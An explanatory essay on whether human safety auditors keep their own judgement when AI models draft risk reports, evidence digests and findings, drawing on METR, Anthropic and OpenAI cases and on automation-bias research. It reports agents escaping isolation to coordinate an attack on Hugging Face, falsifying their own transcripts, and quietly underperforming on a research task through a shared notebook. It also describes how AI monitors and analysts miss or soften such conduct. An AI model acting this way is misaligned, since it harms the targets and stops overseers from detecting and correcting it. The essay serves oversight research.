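# Do human reviewers keep their own judgement when AI drafts the material in safety audits?

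## What does a reviewer do in a safety audit, and where do model-written drafts come in?

In an AI safety audit, people outside the team responsible for an AI system judge whether the evidence supports the claims about its safety. The developer usually makes these claims, for example that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, or that the company would notice if it tried. The auditors read the developer's argument, ask for the evidence behind it, sometimes run their own tests, and publish a judgement. AI models now write some of the text that auditors work from, which raises the question of whether someone who starts from such text still reasons independently enough to catch its errors.

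The field is young. Much of the published work comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. The list of METR's evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* goes back only to March 2023. Krywko reported in September that there is still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026).

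### What the reviewer receives and signs

Developers invite most of these audits, and many start from a risk report, in which a developer states how dangerous its AI systems are and argues for that estimate. A safety case is a similar document that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The report's misalignment section rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. For example, Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 7 is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. A reviewer can assess such a report claim by claim.

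Some assessments don't centre on such a document. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, and for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, would like to see more work of this sort. She argues that companies' present safety claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify cleanly, so outsiders do more good by producing new evidence.

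What reviewers get to see varies a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone and called their review relatively lightweight. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had an unredacted draft, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, sample test data, written answers to a checklist of assumptions, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026),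 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's.

One review is a fair example of the whole process. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the ceiling of most relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed the model met the danger threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

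For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR obtained the survey questions and an account of what happened after the answers came in. Anthropic had gone back to five people who at first gave a more worrying answer. One of them never directly said that the model fell short, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also noticed that the most reassuring option on the form was a chance of "less than 50%", so even if everyone had chosen it, there could still have been considerable risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. It judged the evidence in the report inadequate.

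The audit ends with a published review. METR rates the main claims on whether the developer has given enough information, whether the reasoning holds, and whether METR agrees, and it grades its objections by how much they threaten the conclusion. The developer keeps some control over publication. Anthropic could have vetoed the February review, but it was published without redactions. Later in the year, the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot retrace much of the evidence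 behind such a judgement, so they have to trust that the reviewers interpreted it well.

### Where a model's text can enter

A model's text can enter an audit in the developer's document, in the digest of the raw evidence, or in the reviewer's own findings.

The developer's document is the most visible place where model-written drafts enter an audit. The August risk report contains a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which a model comments on an argument about the dangers of models like itself. That section is labelled, but a paragraph that a model drafted and an employee approved might not be. The reviewer has some protection because everyone knows that the document is under test. The danger is in its framing, because whoever chooses the claims and the order of the evidence also influences which questions the reader thinks to ask. Human authors do this too, but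 a reviewer can ask them why a sentence is there and expect a reason. An employee who only approved a model's sentence may have none to give. When a model drafts the text, polished prose is also no longer a sign that somebody thought the matter through.

Reviewers use digests of the evidence because there is too much to read. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. So reviewers have models do the reading, as METR and the research group Redwood did with about 1,300 very long transcripts in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A digest can undermine a reviewer's judgement by leaving out evidence. The reviewer may weigh everything in it carefully and confirm that every quotation is accurate, but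 still have the wrong picture because an important transcript was left out. They could discover the gap only by going back to the raw material, which the digest is meant to save them from reading.

When a model drafts the findings themselves, the reviewer's job changes, even if all the evidence is still available and untouched. A reviewer who starts from a blank page has to decide what the evidence shows, but one who is given a draft with a verdict and reasons can get by with checking whether anything in it looks wrong. That reviewer may never form a view that could compete with the draft's.

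The same model, or closely related models, could also be used in all of these places. If a model that tends to miss a certain kind of failure helped write the risk report, summarised the logs and drafted the finding, the three texts would agree, and a reviewer could easily mistake that agreement for corroboration.

### Two kinds of independence

Public argument about AI auditors has mostly concerned organisational independence, meaning freedom from financial, career or contractual ties to the audited body. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from frontier AI companies or donations from their employees, though it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies. Anthropic says evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and no financial dependence on it. Yet Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic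 will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money, which does not yet exist for this purpose. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledged that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Critics also worry that evaluators will become too friendly with the staff they work beside. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who spoke to Krywko, called desks alongside the staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

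Independent judgement, by contrast, means that the reviewer's conclusion rests on their own reading of the evidence and could have differed from the draft. An invented case shows how one can occur without the other.

Suppose an auditor works for a publicly funded institute. She owns no shares, has never worked for an AI company and does not want to. She is assessing a developer's claim that its monitor, a program that watches AI agents for harmful actions, would catch an agent trying to sabotage the company's work. The evidence folder holds the results of 50 staged sabotage attempts, a three-month alert log and incident notes. A model has read the folder and drafted a finding that the monitor flagged 47 of the 50 attempts, that staff looked at every alert within a day, and that the evidence supports the claim. She opens the alert log, which the draft cites, confirms that staff did respond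 within a day, then softens one adjective in the draft and signs it.

Nobody could have bribed her, but she looked only at what the draft pointed to, so she was unlikely to reach a different conclusion. By contrast, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with a review by two of the company's own employees. Reviewers like these lack organisational independence, but they may still read the evidence for themselves and disagree with their colleagues.

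### The errors and how to count them

Suppose the draft reports 47 flagged attempts, but the test results in the auditor's folder show 41. This is an error of commission, meaning the draft includes something false or unsupported. Suppose also that, according to the incident notes, the monitor was off for nine days while agents kept working, and the draft doesn't mention it. This is an error of omission, meaning the draft leaves out something important. Anyone who compares the draft with the test results will find the wrong number. But nothing in the draft points to the nine days, so to find them the auditor has to open the incident notes, which she has no particular reason to do.

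Her acceptance of the finding is overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output when the reviewer could have found the error. If the developer had withheld the test results and the notes, she would have been mistaken but not overreliant, because she could not have found the error.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for information, and it would explain why the reviewer opened one file out of three. Anchoring is the pull of a first estimate on later judgements, even when people try to correct for it. If she did open the test results and correct the figure to 41, she might still call the monitor "strong" because she started from 94 percent, while a colleague who saw 82 percent first would have written "adequate". Anchoring can also happen without AI. One of METR's smaller complaints about the staff survey was that its key question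 came under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which might have anchored people towards reassuring answers.

The catch rate is the share of errors in a draft that the reviewer finds. It can seldom be measured in a real audit, because nobody knows how many errors the draft contained. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version, after Anthropic had revised its report, listed 9 and 3. The reviewers found problems and the developer acted on some of them, but these counts don't measure how many problems everyone missed. Researchers get around this with seeded errors, which are known mistakes they place in a draft to test whether reviewers find them. In the invented audit, somebody would take a sound finding and change 41 to 47, or delete the sentence about the nine days, and keep a record. It makes sense to count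 wrong numbers and missing facts separately, since a reviewer could do well on the first and badly on the second.

All this bears on one practical question: does a human signature on a model-drafted finding add a check, and how would one know?

A reviewer's signature is useful only to the extent that the reviewer is more likely to withhold it from a wrong finding than from a right one. Suppose 10 of 100 draft findings are wrong, each because of a single error. A reviewer who signs everything leaves all 10 wrong findings in the audit, the same number as with no review. A reviewer who catches 6 of the 10 and never rejects a sound finding signs 94, of which 4 are wrong. This reduces the share of wrong findings from 10 percent to a little over 4 percent.

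A reviewer who reads the drafts carefully can be hard to tell apart from one who doesn't, because if the drafts are mostly good, both will agree with them most of the time. Planting errors in the drafts would distinguish them, as would reperformance, the auditing term for redoing a piece of work independently and comparing the results. Another option is to give the same evidence to people working unaided, who reach a conclusion without seeing any AI output on the question, and compare what they find. Cotra suggests a check that needs no experiment, in which evaluators publish the evidence and methods behind their conclusions so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. This helps less where the developer has redacted the evidence.

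There are few experiments of this kind on AI safety auditors. Most evidence on how people check AI-written material comes from other fields, where errors are often easier to define and somebody already knows the right answer.

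## What has happened when safety reviewers worked from model-written material?

The most detailed public example is an incident investigation from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outsiders then spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to work out what the agents had done and why. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR.

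Their task was narrower than a safety audit. They answered seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own inquiry. But an auditor who has to draw a finding from a mass of logs does much the same work, so most of the difficulties they had should also arise in safety audits.

The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) estimated that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. That averages seven or eight novels per transcript, which might have taken an investigator six days of full-time reading.

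### Who read the transcripts

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, which they ran as a large team of "analysis agents". They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

For the main searches, the model went through all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or thinking about warning a human. In each stretch of text, it listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The investigators had also used AI help to write the rating scale. Another analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, looked up parts of the transcripts behind them, and wrote up how common the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy examples.

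The investigators worked largely from those documents. They also read many of the agents' messages themselves, and passages from many transcripts, but an analysis agent had usually picked the passages. So a model had often selected, explained and ranked a piece of evidence before a person read it.

The investigators struggled to spot-check this work because a single message or line of reasoning made little sense without its context, and recovering the context took a lot more reading. For example, they at first thought the word "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of some joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, was often difficult to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. In the end, the investigators wrote, they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial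 extent in practice".

The reviewers had no time to read much of the analysis from two of the twelve searches, one on large joint projects and the other on how the agents organised themselves into teams. For a third search, on how agents dealt with automated security checks, they relied instead on examples from an earlier search of about 285 transcripts.

### Mistakes that went unnoticed

An analysis agent preparing an early chart left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, asked to look for anything interesting, returned many claims that did not hold up when checked, along with some good examples of conflict between agents. The investigators expect that there are other errors they have not caught.

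The omissions are more worrying, and there is some evidence of their size. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work and added a search for it on their third visit. That search found at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of falsified entries, but it missed several cases the investigators already knew about. If they had stopped after the first search, they would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

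The results also depended heavily on how the model interpreted its instructions. The final search found that at least 20 percent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other forms of cheating, were around 50 percent. The investigators think the model interpreted its instructions too narrowly and that 20 percent is too low. They could judge this because they had seen both estimates, whereas a reviewer who receives a finished draft normally sees only one.

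### A model judging its own kind

The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to uncritically accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. This is a bias in one direction, so the resulting errors don't cancel out the way scattered errors partly may.

In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, under an innocuous description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators considered its account substantially misleading. When they asked another analysis agent to review the behaviour, it replied that the first account might have *overstated* the problem, because the attacker had approval from "the board" and, for all the attacker knew, from the code's owner. The board was the message board where the attacking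 agents coordinated, so its approval came from other attackers.

The second check made the account more lenient when it should have become stricter. A reviewer who saw only the two AI accounts would have thought the question was whether the first was too harsh. The investigators knew enough about the episode to reject both. They saw no sign that either analysis agent had understated the deception on purpose.

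Some of the attacking agents had made the same mistake. They reported alarming findings to the message board instead of to a human, as if the board were a reasonable authority. This may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if the analyst and the agents reasoned in similar ways, and they were closely related. GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last and largest batch were its own. Most of the others came from an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators could not query.

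METR and Redwood listed three limits of relying on these analysts. There may be errors that nobody caught. The analysts' biases have probably influenced the investigators' own impressions, for instance by making the agents look better-intentioned, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were. And the investigators had no robust protection against an analyst that lied to them. They didn't notice any lies but were not confident that they would have. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might make a model more inclined to collude.

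The charitable bias matters most for one of the main findings, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. METR and Redwood's public summary gives this finding one sentence and an example. In the full account, the finding rests largely on a document in which an analysis agent reported that such reasoning was very rare and weak, and on the examples that the model brought up. In one of these, an attacking agent had described an option as "less suspicious", and an analysis agent argued that the word referred to a software filter and not to a person. That may well be right, but a sceptical reader would judge it differently, and the analysis agent was known to read charitably. The OpenAI researchers whom the investigators interviewed had the same impression of the agents, which gives the finding some support. The investigators say that their searches cannot rule out stronger cases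 of such reasoning.

Outside readers are in an even weaker position. The private version for OpenAI quoted more than 100 pieces of the agents' reasoning word for word. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotes in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

### What the investigators could check

Some of the AI's work did well when tested, mostly where a right answer existed. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators used analysis agents to build a method for estimating the times. They tested it by hiding known times and predicting them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, though the largest was about nine hours and the tests favoured stretches where many times were known. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates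 were at most a few minutes off.

Another check was to repeat the work. On the second visit, the investigators wanted to know how much of the attack was covered by the roughly 285 transcripts they had at that point. An analysis agent took a random sample of messages and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the author for 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found 6. The first search had therefore missed at least half of the possible matches, but its main conclusion held because either number meant that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI then supplied the much larger set. When the investigators repeated the exercise with 100 messages, an analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and identified a likely author for 6 more.

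A check like this is much harder to run on a claim about motives. No file records whether an agent meant to deceive a person, so there is no known answer to hide from the model and compare with its own. Many claims in a risk report are about motives.

The investigators defend their method by saying that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The volume of transcripts supports this. Even with a full year, three people who each read the equivalent of a novel a day would get through only about a tenth of them. Greenblatt still called the work, half in jest, a "slop-vestigation" in a remark quoted by Albergotti.

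The investigators also believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written more useful and better calibrated reports. Better prompts helped only somewhat. METR had already concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report* that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. The investigators spent days correcting this material, so their belief deserves weight, but it is untested because nobody repeated the investigation without AI analysts.

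Albergotti treats the case as a real-world test of whether people can use AI to keep AI in check, and thinks it fell short. That seems too strong, because the investigators reconstructed a very complicated event in six days and recognised some of their analysts' worst misreadings. A fairer comparison would be with three people who spent the same six days reading a small random sample of passages themselves. They would have learned far less about the scale of the attack and might have missed rare events, but they might also have understood more accurately how the agents thought. Without that comparison, the case can't show whether the AI-written analysis made the investigators' judgement better or worse on the questions that either approach could have addressed.

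### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

In the same month, Anthropic tried something close to the reverse: it had a model review a draft of the company's August risk report, and included the review in the report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and the company's code, then asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes.

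The review opens by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It calls the text candid and largely faithful, but describes one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also notes that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some of the tests had leaked into the training data. Finally, it criticises Anthropic for redacting all of an incident it describes as among the most informative about alignment, when Anthropic could have published a more abstract version.

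Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report anyway.

These criticisms are mostly about omissions, which are the hardest errors to find from the document alone. The model could compare the draft with the company's internal records and disclose how the company had reached its verdict. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to the review, senior people had argued on both sides of that decision, a disagreement that readers of a finished risk report would seldom learn about.

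The Next Web does not describe any human check of the model's search. Anthropic's reply implies that somebody read the criticisms and agreed with them, which is fairly easy because each one points to something staff can look up. The verdict that the rest was "largely faithful" is harder to confirm, because a person would have to search the same channels and documents for things the model had passed over. Without that search, the three criticisms might cover nearly all of the omissions or only a small part.

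The conflict of interest is also hard to weigh. The model produced arguments for publishing more about an incident relevant to the alignment of Anthropic's models, which one wouldn't expect from a crude attempt to protect itself. But a model might produce the same arguments to seem trustworthy. A human reviewer with the same access could have settled some of this uncertainty. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the report but had not done so when the report came out.

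The August review has already influenced how people read the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites it to support his doubts about how far Anthropic can trust its alignment tests. He also takes it as a sign that the redacted incident might be worse than the ones Anthropic disclosed. He can't see that incident, so on this point he relies on a model's judgement of a model. Readers may have to do this more often, as Anthropic has also included a section called "Claude's review of this assessment" in the alignment chapter of another document about its models.

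### When a model picks what people read

The August report also describes cases in which Anthropic's own staff relied on a model's output to decide where to look. These are internal checks, but an outside auditor with too much material would probably work in a similar way.

The largest case concerned a lapse in Anthropic's safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. To check for misuse, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen everything the contractors had written. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining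 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

This is a sensible way to find out how many of the alarms were false. It reveals little about what the model missed, because apart from the deliberate tests, staff read only what it had flagged. Reading a random sample of the rest would hardly have helped. If the model had overlooked 100 dangerous exchanges, someone who read 10,000 of the 133 million at random would have had less than a 1 percent chance of finding even one. Anthropic would learn more by seeding the data with known dangerous conversations and counting how many the model flags.

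For another of its systems, Anthropic did measure what a model leaves out. The company uses AI monitors to look for harmful actions by agents that its staff use. The monitors raise far too many alarms for people to read, so a second stage filters and summarises them, and researchers look at around 50 agent runs a week. Mowshowitz reports that this second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards many real problems, and in two cases most of them. He thinks this is probably tolerable if the losses are roughly random, since a persistent problem would still show up eventually. If the filter always drops the same kind of problem, the researchers may never see one, and they couldn't detect the pattern from a sample of what got through.

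People can also miss a problem that no one has filtered out. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recounts a legitimate safety experiment in which a group of Claude agents looked for training data that seems harmless but would make a model misaligned. The researchers followed the work mainly through automated scores, the agents' datasets, and summaries. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish the existing ones, and wrote this in a notebook that all the agents shared. Other agents read the note and did the same.

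The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone thought progress was a bit slow and opened the notebook, where the agents had written down what they were doing.

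## Why does reading a draft first change what a reviewer notices?

Suppose a developer has built a filter to stop its model from helping people write malicious software, and an auditor must judge whether the filter is good enough. The evidence folder holds reports on twelve tests, each using a different kind of attack. The filter did well in eleven. In the twelfth, the testers spread a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages, and the filter let through 9 of 20 attempts. An AI model has drafted a finding that describes the eleven good results accurately, leaves out the twelfth test and rates the filter "adequate".

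A colleague who started from the folder would probably open all twelve reports and might well call the filter weak. The auditor starts from the draft, and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could lead him to a different answer. Each would affect a different stage of his work and cause different mistakes. Almost all the evidence for them comes from areas other than safety audits, such as puzzles, writing tasks and medicine.

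### Attention to a source that is usually right

The idea that a reliable machine makes people less watchful is much older than language models. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people who worked with automated systems and decision aids. Researchers had usually treated complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system closely enough, as separate from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both. Complacency arises when people do several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts and beginners are both prone to it.

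If that is right, an auditor with a single finding to check might check it well. With thirty findings and a deadline, he will look hardest at whatever seems most likely to be wrong, and if the last forty drafts were accurate, the next one won't seem likely to be wrong. Even a diligent auditor could work this way. If one draft in 50 contains a serious error and a full check takes two hours, he spends about 100 hours for every error he finds. Catching a serious error in a safety audit could easily justify 100 hours, but almost every two-hour check will seem wasted. If a better model makes only one serious error in 500 drafts, he spends about 1,000 hours for each error, and he will be more tempted to skip the check.

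Language models have made checking harder. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who studied how people review AI-written plans and drafts, point out that reviewers used to judge a single prediction or recommendation, but now often have to decide whether the AI took the right approach. In the older research, the closest parallel to a draft that omits the twelfth test is an alarm that fails to sound. An operator knows which fault the alarm should signal, but there is no fixed list of what a draft finding should mention, so an auditor is less likely to notice an omission.

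### Less effort when the work looks finished

A complete draft makes the remaining job look like approval. The auditor still checks it, but he does the easy checks. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, recount Vasconcelos and colleagues' explanation that people weigh effort against benefit, and so rely less on an AI's answer when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. In an audit, checking a figure takes much less effort than finding out whether a test is missing, so the auditor should catch wrong numbers far more often than omissions.

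*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides striking evidence that people let a language model do their thinking. The two Wharton School researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, some in a laboratory and most online. Each person got seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

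Participants with AI access could question a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as much as they liked while they worked. Shaw and Nave had given the chatbot hidden instructions to answer a random selection of the puzzles correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time in this experiment and 73.2 percent of the time across all three experiments.

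Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person stops working out an answer and adopts the machine's with little scrutiny. They see AI as a third system of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the work to managers in those terms. But automation bias and the ordinary wish to save effort would predict most of the results without a third system.

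The 79.8 percent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people reach the same wrong answer unaided, so some who "followed" the chatbot would have given that answer anyway. People also chose when to consult it, and may have done so mostly on the puzzles they found hardest. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is better evidence, because the experiment randomized who had access and when the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot only affected people on the puzzles where they consulted it, it lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect for an optional tool.

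In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave also tried to make people work harder. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. It also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

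But people in the motivated group still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked without it, answering 45.5 percent of puzzles correctly instead of 64.2 percent. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy overall but did not reliably change how well people distinguished good advice from bad.

Professional auditors should do better than these participants in some respects, because they have expertise, days instead of seconds, and a reputation to protect. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test or enjoyed effortful thinking more were also less likely to be misled, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to be. But participants had everything they needed to spot the error on the screen, whereas an auditor may never open the file that contains the failed test. Auditors also rarely learn whether their previous findings were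 right, and the experiment combined payment with feedback, so the effect of payment alone is unknown.

### Fluent prose taken as sound reasoning

The draft an auditor reads might say that the filter "held up across all major categories of attack". This sounds as if someone compared the categories and decided which were major. Perhaps nobody did, and the phrase hides the missing twelfth test. If people take fluent writing as a sign of careful thought, they will tend to miss a gap in an argument when the sentences on either side fit together well.

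Welzel and Vincent describe earlier work in which people treated a consistent tone and a clear structure as signs of expertise. According to Ghosh and colleagues, adding an explanation to an AI's answer can fail to reduce overreliance and may even increase it, because people take the presence of an explanation as evidence of competence and don't examine what it contains. Audit findings consist mostly of explanation, so an AI draft may affect reviewers in the same way.

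Shaw and Nave, too, think that the chatbot's fluent and confident answers made people less wary. Their experiments can't confirm this, because the chatbot was fluent and confident whether it was right or wrong, and the same results could come from people saving effort. Testing the explanation would take an experiment that varied the style and kept the content the same. Welzel and Vincent report that in the closest experiment, by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when the AI expressed doubt with words like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. So wording can change how much people rely on an answer, but it is much less certain that polish alone does so in a ten-page audit finding.

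### A search that follows the draft

A diligent auditor might open four of the eleven test reports that the draft cites and find every figure correct. He would then trust the draft more, but even checking all eleven would not tell him about the failed test in the twelfth report, which the draft leaves out.

If this mechanism is at work, reviewers should miss omissions in particular, even when they don't trust the draft. An auditor who suspects every sentence may still check only those sentences, and telling him to be more sceptical might make him recheck them without looking for what is missing. This is probably the most important mechanism in the example here, since he would still not see the failed test even if nearly all the others were weak.

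Some evidence from medicine suggests that people look at less when a machine points things out. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment on colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which participants moved their eyes less when AI was helping them look for growths. They also cite a mammography experiment in which merely expecting computer support made people search less well.

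That is fairly different from an audit. A mark on a screen draws the eye within a fraction of a second, while an auditor has hours to think of listing the folder's contents. The METR and Redwood investigation is closer to the auditor's situation, because the investigators could have checked every example from their first search for deception without learning that it had missed the falsified transcripts.

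### Anchoring on the verdict

Suppose the auditor does find the twelfth report. He adds a sentence about it to the finding and turns to the rating. Because the draft rating is "adequate", he may ask whether one failed test is bad enough to change it, and settle on "adequate, with one limitation". His colleague, who has no rating in front of her, asks how to rate a filter that lets through nearly half of a certain kind of attack. They could publish different ratings even though they know the same facts.

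Unlike the earlier mechanisms, anchoring can therefore distort a reviewer's verdict even when they have found the error. Scoring reviewers only on the errors they find would not reveal this distortion.

Psychologists have mostly demonstrated anchoring with numbers. The closest test with whole drafts is an experiment by Welzel and Vincent. They asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and write two pieces about it, one analytical and one creative. Each participant had an AI suggestion for at least one piece. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analysis, and a set of points with a proposed structure for the creative piece. Two texts about the same story will be somewhat alike in any case, so Welzel and Vincent compared every text with the AI's suggestion, including texts by people who had not seen it.

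People who had seen the complete answer wrote texts that were closer to it in wording and sentiment. The shift in sentiment matters more for audits, since much of a verdict is in its tone, for example in whether the reviewer writes that a filter that failed a test has a "limitation" or a "hole". But the experiment shows only that people write something closer to a draft they have seen. The suggestions contained no mistakes, and participants were free to reuse them, so staying close was reasonable. The type of suggestion also varied with the task, so it is hard to say whether complete drafts influence people more than outlines do. A direct test would give auditors the same evidence and drafts that differ only in the rating.

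### Borrowed confidence

A reviewer who feels unsure can read more or ask a colleague. That only works if how unsure they feel depends on the quality of the work, and once they have seen a ready answer, it may no longer do so.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 percent on average, compared with 65.3 percent for people without it. Some of this rise was justified, because the chatbot improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points, averaged over its right and wrong answers. But confidence rose by 11.7 points, more than twice as much, and it was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers from the chatbot.

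The third experiment measured how confident people were in their answer to each puzzle. More confident answers were more likely to be correct, but people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Ghosh and colleagues describe a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which workers with more confidence in AI put less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities tended to apply closer scrutiny. This is a correlation, and it could arise because skilled people have both more confidence in themselves and better habits.

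In the invented audit, borrowed confidence would be the last effect to appear, when the auditor signs. He has read a clear finding and confirmed several figures, so he feels he knows the filter well. He doesn't ask for a second opinion, and he writes that he agrees with the developer without adding any doubts. Readers of his published review will probably take his certainty as information about the filter, although much of that certainty came from the draft.

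### Loss of practice

These mechanisms can all affect someone on the first day of working from a draft. Another may act over months or years. An auditor who always starts from drafts gets a lot of practice at checking, but little at opening a folder and deciding what the evidence would need to show. He might eventually do this badly even when there is no draft.

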